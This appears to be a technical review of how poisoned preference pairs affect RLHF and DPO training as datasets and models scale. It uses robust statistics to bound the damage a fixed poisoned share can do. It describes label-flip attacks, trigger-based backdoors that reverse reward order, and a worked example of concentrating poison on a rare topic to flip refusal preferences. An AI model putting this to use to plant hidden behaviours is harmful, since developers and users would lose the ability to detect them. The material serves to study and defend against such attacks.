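# Poisoned Preference Data and Scale: Do Larger Datasets and Models Resist a Fixed Share of Adversarial Pairs?

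## Preference learning, poisoned pairs and three kinds of scaling

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model to fit judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements often come from people outside the company, such as contractors, crowdworkers and chatbot users, and a developer cannot vet every contributor. This leaves room for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the finished model behaves. It therefore matters whether an adversary who controls some of the data loses influence simply because the dataset or the model grows.

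### How developers collect preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Many poisoning experiments take their pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset was built. Crowdworkers typed a message to a language model, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each, so a poisoned share of 1% is less than the average contribution of one of these workers.

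Other developers collect preference data differently. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. They split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, so one hostile ranking can yield 36 bad pairs. One training set in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of attacks on preference data, has 349,000 pairs derived from an online community's upvotes and downvotes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues point out in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that chatbot providers also gather ratings from ordinary users and periodically retrain on them.

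Even honest labels are noisy, so a single reversed label does not stand out. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai's crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. The developer usually cannot trace a reversed label either. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *PoisonBench*, their benchmark of poisoning attacks, that model owners tend to lack the full history of their pairs.

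### From labels to a trained model

To learn from such labels, developers need a rule that connects the quality of two answers to the chance that a person picks one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(A beats B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

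where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0 the label is a coin toss; at 1 the better answer wins 73% of the time, and at 3 it wins 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so pairs carry information only about differences.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of

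−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with y_w the answer labelled better and y_l the other one. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. To see why, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The margin is then θ·d, where d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the difference between the two answers' features, and the chance that A wins is σ(θ·d). So d is the input, the label is the outcome, and θ is the list of weights to estimate. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove that the reduction holds for both of the main training methods under linear assumptions. Real networks learn their features during training, so for them the match is only approximate. It is still useful, because statisticians studied regression on corrupted data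 long before anyone tuned a chatbot.

The first method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on the pairs, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has a known best solution: the ideal language model π gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference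 optimization, or DPO, averaged over pairs:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the reward is implicit. It measures how much more probable an answer is under the tuned model than under the starting one. An adversary who corrupts the pairs therefore affects the language model directly in DPO and through the reward model in RLHF.

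### What an adversary can do to the pairs

The simplest attack reverses preference labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) model an attacker who can choose which labels to reverse, up to a maximum of K. This choice distinguishes the attack from ordinary annotation error, which has no target. The prompt and both answers stay the same, and in the regression the flip changes only the sign of d.

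The effect of flipping one label depends on the pair. Under DPO, the gradient, which is the adjustment a pair produces in training, is largest for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 3, an honestly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.05 in the gradient. Reversing the label raises the weight to about 0.95 and reverses the direction of the adjustment, so at that moment in training one flipped label offsets about twenty honest copies of the same pair. If the model favours neither answer, one flip offsets one honest label. The number of flipped labels therefore understates the effect that a flip on a clear-cut pair can have, at least until training has shifted the model's margin on that pair.

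A more capable adversary writes text. In one attack, Fu and colleagues edit the preferred answer to mention a chosen brand or political figure, changing as little else as possible. *Best-of-Venom* uses a similar method to insert favourable or unfavourable mentions of a target entity. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) theoretically analyses attackers who add new pairs to an existing dataset.

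The annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) falls between these extremes, writing the prompts and the labels while the model writes the answers. Hillel and colleagues study an ordinary user under much the same restriction. The user cannot dictate an answer, but can phrase prompts so that the model sometimes produces the wanted one, and then vote for it.

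Any of these attackers can add a trigger, a feature of the prompt, such as a rare word or an everyday phrase, that switches on the planted behaviour. The link between trigger and behaviour is called a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr describe the aim as reversing the reward order, so that the harmful answer scores higher than the harmless one when the prompt contains the trigger. The harmless answer still scores higher on normal prompts.

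### What the adversary wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs (an availability attack) from poisoning that changes its behaviour on a small set of inputs, as backdoors do. The attacker's goal affects how much poison is needed. NIST notes that an availability attack by label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. General degradation is also easier to detect because it shows up in routine performance tests, whereas a good backdoor does not affect the results of those tests.

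Researchers therefore measure different things. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compare how well a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean model predict ordinary text. They study pre-training, which comes before preference learning, and they use larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers do because they are interested in overall damage. Fu and colleagues measure a backdoor by its attack success. For a planted brand name, this is how often the brand appears in answers when the trigger is present, minus how often it appears in a cleanly trained model's answers. A second score measures how normal the model looks without the trigger. A larger dataset could protect average quality without weakening the backdoor, so a result about one measure is weak evidence about the other.

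### Three things that can grow

Let n be the number of preference pairs, ε the poisoned share and m the number of poisoned pairs, so that m = εn. "More data" can mean increasing n with ε fixed, which raises m, or increasing n with m fixed, which lowers ε. Increasing model size is a third kind of scaling.

| Case | Pairs (n) | Poisoned share (ε) | Poisoned number (m) | Clean pairs | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
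| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 1× |
| More pairs, same poisoned share | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1× |
| More clean pairs, same poisoned number | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 999,900 | 1× |
| More parameters, same data | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 10× |

Growth at a fixed share describes an adversary who contributes more poisoned pairs as the dataset grows. If one annotator in a hundred is hostile and the developer hires a hundred times as many from the same pool, ε stays the same and m rises a hundredfold. Growth at a fixed number describes an adversary with a limited supply of accounts or working hours, whose contribution stays the same while the honest data grow. Each assumption is reasonable for some adversary, but the two can give opposite impressions of the same attack, since 100 poisoned pairs are 1% of a dataset of 10,000 and 0.01% of a dataset of 1 million.

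Researchers limit the attacker either to a number of poisoned samples or to a share of the data. Yang and colleagues use a number, while K. Zhou and colleagues let their attacker inspect the whole dataset and then set a given share of the labels at will. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, objected to using percentages in work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers train larger models on more text, so even a small fixed percentage would mean an implausible amount of poison for a large model. The paper therefore fixes the number of poisoned samples.

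Data and parameters tend to rise together in practice, which makes the experiments easy to misread. In the main runs by Souly and colleagues, each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. This is realistic, but it changes the amount of clean data and the size of the model at once. To separate them, the team also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) come closer to the last row in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, where they tuned 24 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which a fixed share of up to 2% was poisoned.

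### Two intuitions that pull apart

Intuitively, adding clean pairs should reduce the influence of poisoned ones. According to Hillel and colleagues, this is one reason people have regarded training on user feedback as low-risk, since with enough users, no single malicious user should have much influence. The argument looks strongest when the number of poisoned pairs is fixed. In the table, the number of clean pairs per poisoned pair rises from 99 to 9,999. Each pair adds one term to the loss, so the poisoned share of the sum falls a hundredfold.

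At a fixed poisoned share, the ratio of clean to poisoned pairs stays at 99 to 1 however large the dataset becomes, so any hope that more data will help must rest on something other than dilution. More data do make the true pattern clearer, which might make the pairs that violate it easier to discount. The hope for larger models is that a better grasp of language and of people's wishes will make them harder to mislead with a few bad labels. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data in the training mix, though that experiment involved no adversary.

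To outvote the poisoned pairs, the clean pairs must also bear on the same issue. Suppose that, in the linear version, one feature marks a harmful answer to a prompt that contains the trigger. If no clean prompt contains the trigger, this feature is zero in every clean pair, so even a million more clean pairs would provide no evidence about its weight.

The pessimistic intuition is that whatever makes a model quicker to learn a pattern should also make it quicker to learn a planted one, because nothing in the loss distinguishes honest pairs from poisoned ones. Larger language models generally need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, which Bowen and colleagues cite as background to their study. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which concerns training on example answers instead of preference pairs, already reported that larger models needed fewer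 training iterations to reach the same rate of planted errors. Souly and colleagues describe both the optimistic and the pessimistic intuition: the extra clean data that come with a larger model could dilute the poison, but the larger model can also learn from fewer poisoned examples.

However, a model sample-efficient enough to learn a planted rule from 100 pairs may also need fewer clean pairs to learn the true preference. When the poisoned pairs contradict the clean ones, as label flips without a trigger do, it is unclear whether sample efficiency helps the attack more than it helps the model learn the true preference. A trigger can remove this conflict, because a sufficiently flexible model can follow the poisoned pairs on prompts that contain the trigger and the clean pairs on ordinary prompts.

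## What robust statistics says about a fixed share of bad data

Adding preference pairs averages out the noise in the honest labels, even when the poisoned share stays fixed. Results from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, show that there is a limit to how much this helps. Most results in the field concern simpler problems than preference learning, such as locating the centre of a cloud of points, but the central argument needs almost no assumptions about the problem and applies directly to preference labels.

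### How much power the adversary has

In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each data point comes with probability 1−ε from the true distribution P and with probability ε from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses. The developer therefore sees draws from (1−ε)P + εQ. The adversary picks Q without looking at the honest points and cannot remove any of them. Hostile annotators who make up 1% of a workforce and never see their colleagues' answers fit this description fairly well.

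Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, analyze a more powerful adversary. Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n points and replaces up to εn of them with anything it chooses. Someone who broke into the finished dataset would have this power. Any proof that no method can beat Huber's adversary also applies to this one.

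When an adversary can change only labels, the harm it can do depends on whether it also chooses which labels to change. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2021), Chen, Koehler and colleagues study linear regression, where the label is a number. Their algorithm reduces the error to roughly ε times the noise level, for any ε below one half, if the labels the adversary may rewrite are chosen at random. No method can achieve this if the adversary chooses them. Suppose that a feature is zero in all but a share ε of the data. Only those points carry information about the feature's weight, and the adversary can rewrite all their labels. It can therefore make a true weight of R indistinguishable from a true weight of −R, so the unavoidable error grows with R, however little noise there is.

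An adversary who can corrupt only randomly chosen examples, but can rewrite their inputs as well as their labels, does the same damage. The attackers in the papers by Zhou, Wu and Orabona and by Yang, Xu and Lai choose which preference labels to alter, so they resemble the more dangerous kind of label-only adversary.

### The breakdown point

A traditional measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work, and its simpler finite-sample form to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

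The ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 5 million moves the mean to about a million but leaves the median at 3. One bad point can ruin the mean at any sample size, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows. To ruin the median of five ratings, an adversary must replace three of them. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) shows that for n ratings the adversary must replace (n+1)/2, rounded down.

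One half is also the limit for any estimator of a centre that shifts by the same amount as the data when all points shift equally. Once half the points are in a distant cluster, nothing in the data shows which cluster is honest.

Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the usual reward-model loss, can be as fragile as the mean. Li and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models*, put its breakdown point at essentially zero for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several hidden groups. Preference labels are safer because a pair's contribution to the gradient of the logistic loss can never exceed the size of the feature difference between its two answers. One flipped label therefore does limited damage unless the features are extreme.

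The breakdown point is a poor guide for preference data. A method that ignored the data and always answered zero would never break down. Davies and Gather give a more realistic example, a version of logistic regression with a mild penalty on large weights. Its breakdown point is close to 1 because the weights stay finite as long as a handful of clean points remain. But a model with finite weights can still rank a harmful answer above a harmless one. A developer needs to know how wrong the model becomes at ε = 1%, and that requires a different argument.

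### Why more data cannot settle the question

Suppose an adversary supplies 1% of a million comparisons between the same two answers, A and B. If honest raters slightly prefer B and give A 490,000 of their 990,000 votes, the adversary can add 10,000 votes for A and bring it to 500,000. If honest raters slightly prefer A and give it 500,000 votes, the adversary can vote for B instead, which leaves A at 500,000. The developer sees an even split in both cases, and would see the same split in a billion comparisons with the same proportions.

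The general argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a single yes-or-no label, it is the difference in the probability of a yes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of each possible data point under two candidate truths, and let their total variation distance be t = ε/(1−ε).

1. If p₁ is the truth, the adversary places bad data only where p₂ is larger than p₁, in proportion to the gap: Q₁ = (p₂ − p₁)/t. The gaps add up to t, so Q₁ is a proper probability distribution.
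2. The developer then sees (1−ε)p₁ + ε(p₂ − p₁)/t at those points. Since ε/t = 1−ε, this simplifies to (1−ε)p₂. Everywhere else the developer sees (1−ε)p₁. The observed distribution is therefore (1−ε) times whichever of p₁ and p₂ is larger.
3. If p₂ is the truth, the adversary does the reverse and places bad data where p₁ is larger. The result is again (1−ε) times the larger of the two.

If the two possible true distributions are closer together than ε/(1−ε), the adversary needs only part of its share of the data to make them look the same and can fill the rest with imitations of honest data. Either way, the observed distributions are identical, so any method behaves the same way whichever one is true. For at least one of them, its error must be at least half the distance between the two.

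*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses this construction to derive a general lower bound on the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method in the worst case that the assumptions allow. Up to constants, the minimax error is at least as large as both the best achievable error on clean data and the distance between the two most different truths that the adversary can make look alike. Only the clean-data error depends on n.

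The developer cannot determine the poisoned share from the data, because an honest tie with no adversary would also produce an even split between A and B. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that this share, ε, is impossible to estimate when the bad data can take any form.

A 1% adversary could reverse only a near-tie between A and B, but it can reverse a much stronger preference on a rare topic, because total variation weights each disagreement by how often it comes up. Suppose that 2% of honest pairs concern one kind of request, and that on these pairs honest raters prefer a refusal 73% of the time, the rate that the Bradley–Terry model gives for a margin of 1. The total variation distance between this world and one in which they prefer it only 27% of the time is 0.02 × 0.46, or about 0.009. This is below the threshold for a 1%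 adversary, which is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.010, so no method can tell the two worlds apart, although honest raters in them hold clearly opposite views.

For example, of 990,000 honest pairs, 19,800 concern the rare request, and about 14,450 of those favour refusal while 5,350 do not. If the adversary uses all 10,000 bad pairs on this topic, the pairs against refusal rise to 15,350 and become the majority. They remain the majority in a dataset a hundred times larger with the same shares, because every count grows by the same factor. The attack requires an adversary who can choose which prompts to label, as the annotator in Rando and Tramèr's study can.

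### How the error falls, and where it stops

The standard test case is a Gaussian mean. Each data point is a list of d numbers, each equal to an unknown true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The task is to recover the d true values, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the truth. Chen, Gao and Ren prove that the minimax error under Huber contamination is of the order

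√(d/n) + ε.

The √(d/n) term is ordinary sampling error, which exists even without an adversary and shrinks as n grows. The ε term is the contamination bias, which does not depend on n. Its size follows from the argument above. Two Gaussians whose centres are a small distance δ apart have a total variation distance of about 0.4δ, so an adversary who controls 1% of the data can hide a difference of roughly 0.025 standard deviations.

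Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, and ignore constants. With 100,000 data points, the sampling error is 0.1, ten times the contamination bias. More data helps a great deal at this size, even though the number of poisoned points grows in proportion. The two terms become equal at n = d/ε², which is 10 million. Going from 10 million points to 100 million lowers the total error from 0.020 to 0.013, and another factor of ten lowers it only to 0.011. The total stays above 0.010 however much data the developer adds.

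Adding data while the poisoned share stays fixed can therefore look like a successful defence. In an experiment that stops well short of d/ε² samples, total error falls almost as fast as it would on clean data. To detect the contamination bias, the experimenter has to compare the poisoned estimate with a clean one at the same n, or keep adding data until the error levels off.

This pattern extends beyond Gaussians. In their work on general decision theory, Chen, Gao and Ren show that for a broad range of problems, including density estimation, the minimax error in total variation is of the order of the clean-data error or ε, whichever is larger. Under other measures the bias can be worse, and it depends on what the developer may assume about the honest data. If the honest data may have heavy tails and the developer knows only that their variance is bounded, Diakonikolas and Kane put the unavoidable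 error at order √ε instead of ε. At ε = 1% this is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The error is larger because extreme bad points can then pass for honest ones.

### Why dimension still matters

In the minimax formula, d affects only the sampling error, so a problem with many unknowns needs more data but ends up with the same contamination bias as a problem with few. This is true of the best methods, but simple ones do much worse.

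A developer might throw out all points suspiciously far from the centre and average the rest. In d dimensions, the noise in the separate coordinates adds up, so a typical clean point lies about √d from the true centre, or about 32 when d = 1,000. An adversary can therefore place bad points 32 units away without making any of them look unusual. If these points all lie in the same direction and make up a share ε = 1% of the data, they move the average by ε√d, or about 0.32. That is about thirty times the error of ε that the best method achieves, and adding more data does not reduce it.

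Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not solve the problem. The adversary can shift every coordinate by about ε, which again adds up to a total shift of about ε√d. Chen, Gao and Ren point out that this estimator has a high breakdown point, which is another reason not to rely on breakdown points alone. Other classical methods are weak by both standards. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that various methods of rejecting apparent outliers and averaging the rest break down at a share of 1/(d+1) or less, which is about 0.1% for d = 1,000.

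Tukey's median avoids the factor of √d. Each candidate centre's score is the smallest number of points on either side of any flat cut through it, and the median is the candidate with the highest score. Chen, Gao and Ren prove that it attains the minimax rate when ε is below one fifth. But computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical in a thousand dimensions.

Since 2016, computer scientists have found faster algorithms that come close. Diakonikolas and Kane explain the idea behind them. Bad points can move the average far only if many of them pull in roughly the same direction, and such a group leaves a mark on the spread of the data. In the example above, each bad point looks ordinary, but together they raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 11. The filtering algorithm works as follows:

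1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is about what honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the points that lie furthest out along that direction, and repeat.

The algorithm removes some honest points, but more bad ones. For Gaussian-like data with known variance and n of order d/ε² or more, algorithms of this kind have an error of order ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.32 for the average after simple pruning.

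Ordinary preference training has no such step. Reward-model training and DPO both minimise a plain average over the pairs, so they may do considerably worse than the minimax rate, which describes what a developer could achieve in a comparable problem. Switching to a more forgiving loss function does not fully solve the problem. For linear regression, Chen, Koehler and colleagues construct a case in which minimising any convex loss, including Huber's robust loss, leaves an error that grows with the size of the true signal, even though their adversary cannot choose which labels to corrupt.

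The relevant d is not the number of parameters in a language model, so the formula does not show that larger models are easier to poison. If d were the parameter count, a model with billions of parameters and 100,000 pairs would have a sampling term far above 1, which would suggest that it could learn nothing useful even from clean data. Such models do learn, so the effect of model size needs a separate theory.

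### When the number of bad points stays fixed

If the adversary instead supplies a fixed number m of bad points, then ε = m/n and the minimax error becomes √(d/n) + m/n. Both terms go to zero as n grows, but the contamination bias falls faster. With 100 times as much data, the bias falls by a factor of 100 and the sampling error by a factor of only 10. The table compares the two cases for d = 1,000, starting from 1,000 bad points among 100,000 and again ignoring constants.

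| Data points (n) | Sampling error | Bias at a fixed 1% share | Total at a fixed share | Bias with 1,000 bad points | Total at a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 10 million | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 100 million | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

An adversary can add more bad points as the dataset grows and still lose influence, if their number grows slowly enough. Chen, Gao and Ren show that up to about √(dn) bad points leave the rate of convergence unchanged. In the example, this allows 100,000 bad points among 10 million (1%), and a million among a billion (0.1%). More generally, the best method's error goes to zero whenever the number of bad points grows more slowly than n. With a constant share, the number grows in proportion to n, which is just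 fast enough to keep the error from going to zero.

These guarantees hold for good methods, but not for a plain mean. Even when m is fixed, an adversary can place a single bad point as far away as they like, and can increase that distance as the dataset grows.

### What the theorems assume

These results assume that one true set of values generates all the honest data, however many points the developer collects. Preference data may not fit this assumption. A company that hires more raters may bring in people with different tastes, so the values being estimated would change as n grows. Differing tastes also make it less clear what counts as contamination. A filter that removes points pulling together in an unusual direction would remove an organised attack, but it could equally remove the data of a minority of raters who sincerely share an unusual view.

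The theory also assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that the honest data follow the assumed family of distributions. For preference pairs, the usual family is Bradley–Terry with some form of reward function. If no reward function in the family fits what people want, the trained model will be wrong even without an adversary, and more data will not correct it. An error curve that flattens out could therefore come from either this misfit or contamination bias, and only a comparison with a cleanly trained model can distinguish them.

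Finally, the regression guarantees concern error averaged over the clean data, which can be small even when the error on a few inputs is large. A reward model that is badly wrong on one prompt in ten thousand and right on the rest would have a very low average error.

A backdoor fully exploits this gap. If honest prompts never contain the trigger, prompts with the trigger have no weight in the average, and a model could follow the adversary on all of them without increasing the measured error. Two possible ground truths that differ only on those prompts have a total variation distance of zero, so the result for a fixed number of bad points does not help here either.

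## Error bounds for reward models and policies trained on corrupted preferences

When many people compare the same pair of answers, simple arithmetic gives the exact effect of a fixed share of bad labels. Real preference data spread the labels over many pairs, and for such data theorists have proved upper bounds on the damage. These bounds depend on how clear-cut the preferences are and how well the data cover the relevant features.

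### One pair compared many times

Suppose that honest raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a very large number of people compare the two. Under Huber contamination, the adversary does the most harm by always voting for B, which lowers A's share of the votes from p to (1−ε)p. A loses its majority once

ε > 1 − 1/(2p).

An adversary who sees the labels and chooses which ones to flip needs fewer of them than under Huber contamination, where some of the bad votes replace votes that would have gone to B anyway. Flipping only votes for A lowers A's share from p to p − ε, so the majority changes once ε > p − 1/2. Careless raters do much less harm. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the errors go in both directions, and A keeps its majority until ε reaches 50%.

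| Honest win rate of A | Reversed by Huber contamination above | Reversed by chosen flips above | Reversed by random flips above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 40% | 50% |

These thresholds don't depend on the number of votes, but adding honest votes helps if the number of hostile votes stays fixed. A thousand hostile votes for B overturn a 75% honest majority only if there are fewer than 2,000 honest voters.

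Corruption makes the size of a reward gap uncertain well before it makes the sign uncertain. With ε = 5%, A wins 90.25% of the observed comparisons if the honest win rate is 0.95 and the adversary always votes for B. A wins the same share if the honest win rate is 0.90 and the adversary votes for A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward gap is about 2.9 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, and the developer cannot tell which is right by collecting more comparisons. Sampling error stops being the main problem early on, since at a win rate of 0.90 the standard error falls to 5 percentage points after 36 comparisons.

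Win rates of 0.50 and 0.55 are just as hard to separate at ε = 5%, but their reward gaps are only 0 and 0.2. A small error in the win rate becomes an error about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5, 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99, so the reward gap is hardest to measure for clear preferences, even though these are also the hardest to reverse.

The size of the gap matters because ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 1, raising the gap from 2.2 to 2.9 roughly doubles those odds. With β = 0.1, the value that Zhou, Wu and Orabona use in their DPO experiments, the same increase multiplies them by more than 1,700.

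### How the logistic fit breaks down

Pairs rarely repeat in preference datasets, so a reward model has to pool labels across pairs that share features. One bad pair can then affect the scores of many other answers. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) worked out the worst case for logistic regression, the linear version of reward-model training, in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*.

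The analysis starts with data that no set of weights can classify perfectly, to which an adversary adds points. The fitted weights stay finite however extreme those points are, but the adversary can shrink them towards zero with at most 2k added points, where k is the number of features. With all weights at zero, the model predicts 50% for every point, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per point. If the adversary adds a point with a huge feature value and the wrong label, the model is confidently wrong about it unless the weight on that feature is tiny, and the loss grows in proportion to the feature value. When the value is extreme enough, the loss on this one point exceeds the total loss from predicting 50% everywhere, so the best fit has a weight near zero on that feature. The number of added points required does not depend on the dataset size n, so the breakdown point tends to zero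 as n grows.

In one example, Croux and colleagues used a medical dataset with 39 observations and two features, with fitted weights of 5.2 and 4.6. Adding a single mislabelled outlier pushed both weights towards zero and reduced accuracy to close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Shrinking weights are also harder to notice than exploding ones, because the standard errors do not explode with them. The result applies only to added points. Andreas Christmann showed in 1994 that an adversary who replaces enough honest points can send the weights of any sensible estimator to infinity.

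For preference data, collapse to zero requires answers with extreme features. An adversary who only flips labels cannot create such answers, and one who writes text is limited to features the network can produce. Milder shrinkage can occur without outliers. In the one-pair example, if adversarial votes for B make up ε = 5% of the data, A's win rate cannot exceed 95% and the fitted gap cannot exceed 2.9, even if every honest rater prefers A and the true gap is unlimited.

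A linear reward model with weights near zero gives every answer almost the same score. The penalty for moving away from the starting language model then dominates, so the language model changes little. This kind of breakdown wastes the preference training but does not teach the model a behaviour chosen by the adversary. Croux and colleagues counter it by dropping points with unusual features. In simulations with 100 honest points and 11 outliers, their method stayed almost unbiased. It does not protect against wrong labels on pairs with ordinary features.

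### An error bound for RLHF and DPO

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, provide a benchmark for clean data. Given n comparisons between d items with hidden qualities, maximum likelihood estimates the margins of the compared pairs with a mean squared error of order d/n, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The result requires a limit on how far apart the qualities can be, because without one the worst-case error is infinite. The accuracy of the individual quality estimates also depends on which items people compare. With ten items, the upper bound on the squared error is about 20 times larger if people compare only neighbours in a chain than if they compare all pairs equally often.

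Zhou, Wu and Orabona add an adversary who can choose up to εn labels to change. In the linear reward model with d features, they assume that the feature difference between two answers has length at most 1 and that the list of weights has length at most R, so that no true margin exceeds R. With high probability, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fitted margins, taken over the pairs in the dataset, is then at most a constant times

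√ε/γ + √(d/n)/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

The first term is the contamination bias and the second is the sampling error.

The number γ equals p(1−p) for a pair with margin R, so 1/γ is the factor from the one-pair calculation, evaluated at the clearest preference the model allows.

A second bound applies if the data have uniform coverage. To check this, take any direction in the space of features and average the squared feature differences along it. The smallest such average is ξ, and uniform coverage means that ξ is above zero. If one feature differs in only 2% of pairs, and by at most 1, then ξ is at most 0.02. If a feature never differs in any pair, ξ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. With uniform coverage, the error in the weights themselves is at most of order ε/(γξ), plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The proof takes three steps:

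1. At the true weights, the honest labels produce an average gradient of zero, apart from sampling noise that fades as n grows.
2. Changing one label shifts the average gradient by at most 1/n, because no feature difference is longer than 1. The adversary can therefore shift it by at most ε in total.
3. The loss curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least about γξ. A shift of ε in the gradient can therefore move the lowest point of the loss by no more than about ε/(γξ).

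The first bound does not require such coverage, but it contains √ε where the second has ε, again because an adversary can overwrite the label of every pair in which a rare feature matters. If ε is 1% and the feature matters in 1% of pairs, an error of 1 in its weight produces a root-mean-square margin error of √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1, which equals √ε.

### How much the bound guarantees

The next table shows the contamination term √ε/γ at ε = 1%, ignoring the unknown constant. The true and fitted weights both have length at most R, so they are at most 2R apart, and any bound above 2R is uninformative.

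| Largest margin (R) | Win rate at that margin | 1/γ | Contamination term at ε = 1% | Largest possible error (2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2,200 | 20 |

At a poisoned share of 1%, the guarantee is vacuous if some honest preferences have probabilities as high as 99.3%. Uniform coverage rarely helps, because the second bound is smaller only if ξ exceeds √ε, which is 0.1 here. With d features and feature differences of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so the data would need fewer than ten features.

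These are upper bounds, so a large value does not show that an attack would succeed. Zhou, Wu and Orabona conjecture that the ε/ξ dependence under uniform coverage is the best possible. In the general case, their upper bound on the trained model's loss of reward is of order √ε, while the known lower bound is only of order ε. The factor 1/γ reflects real uncertainty about the size of large reward gaps, but it may also exaggerate the practical harm, because an attacker cannot reverse a 99% preference for one pair without flipping at least 49% of its labels. However, pairs share weights, so an error in the size of one gap can change the order of answers elsewhere.

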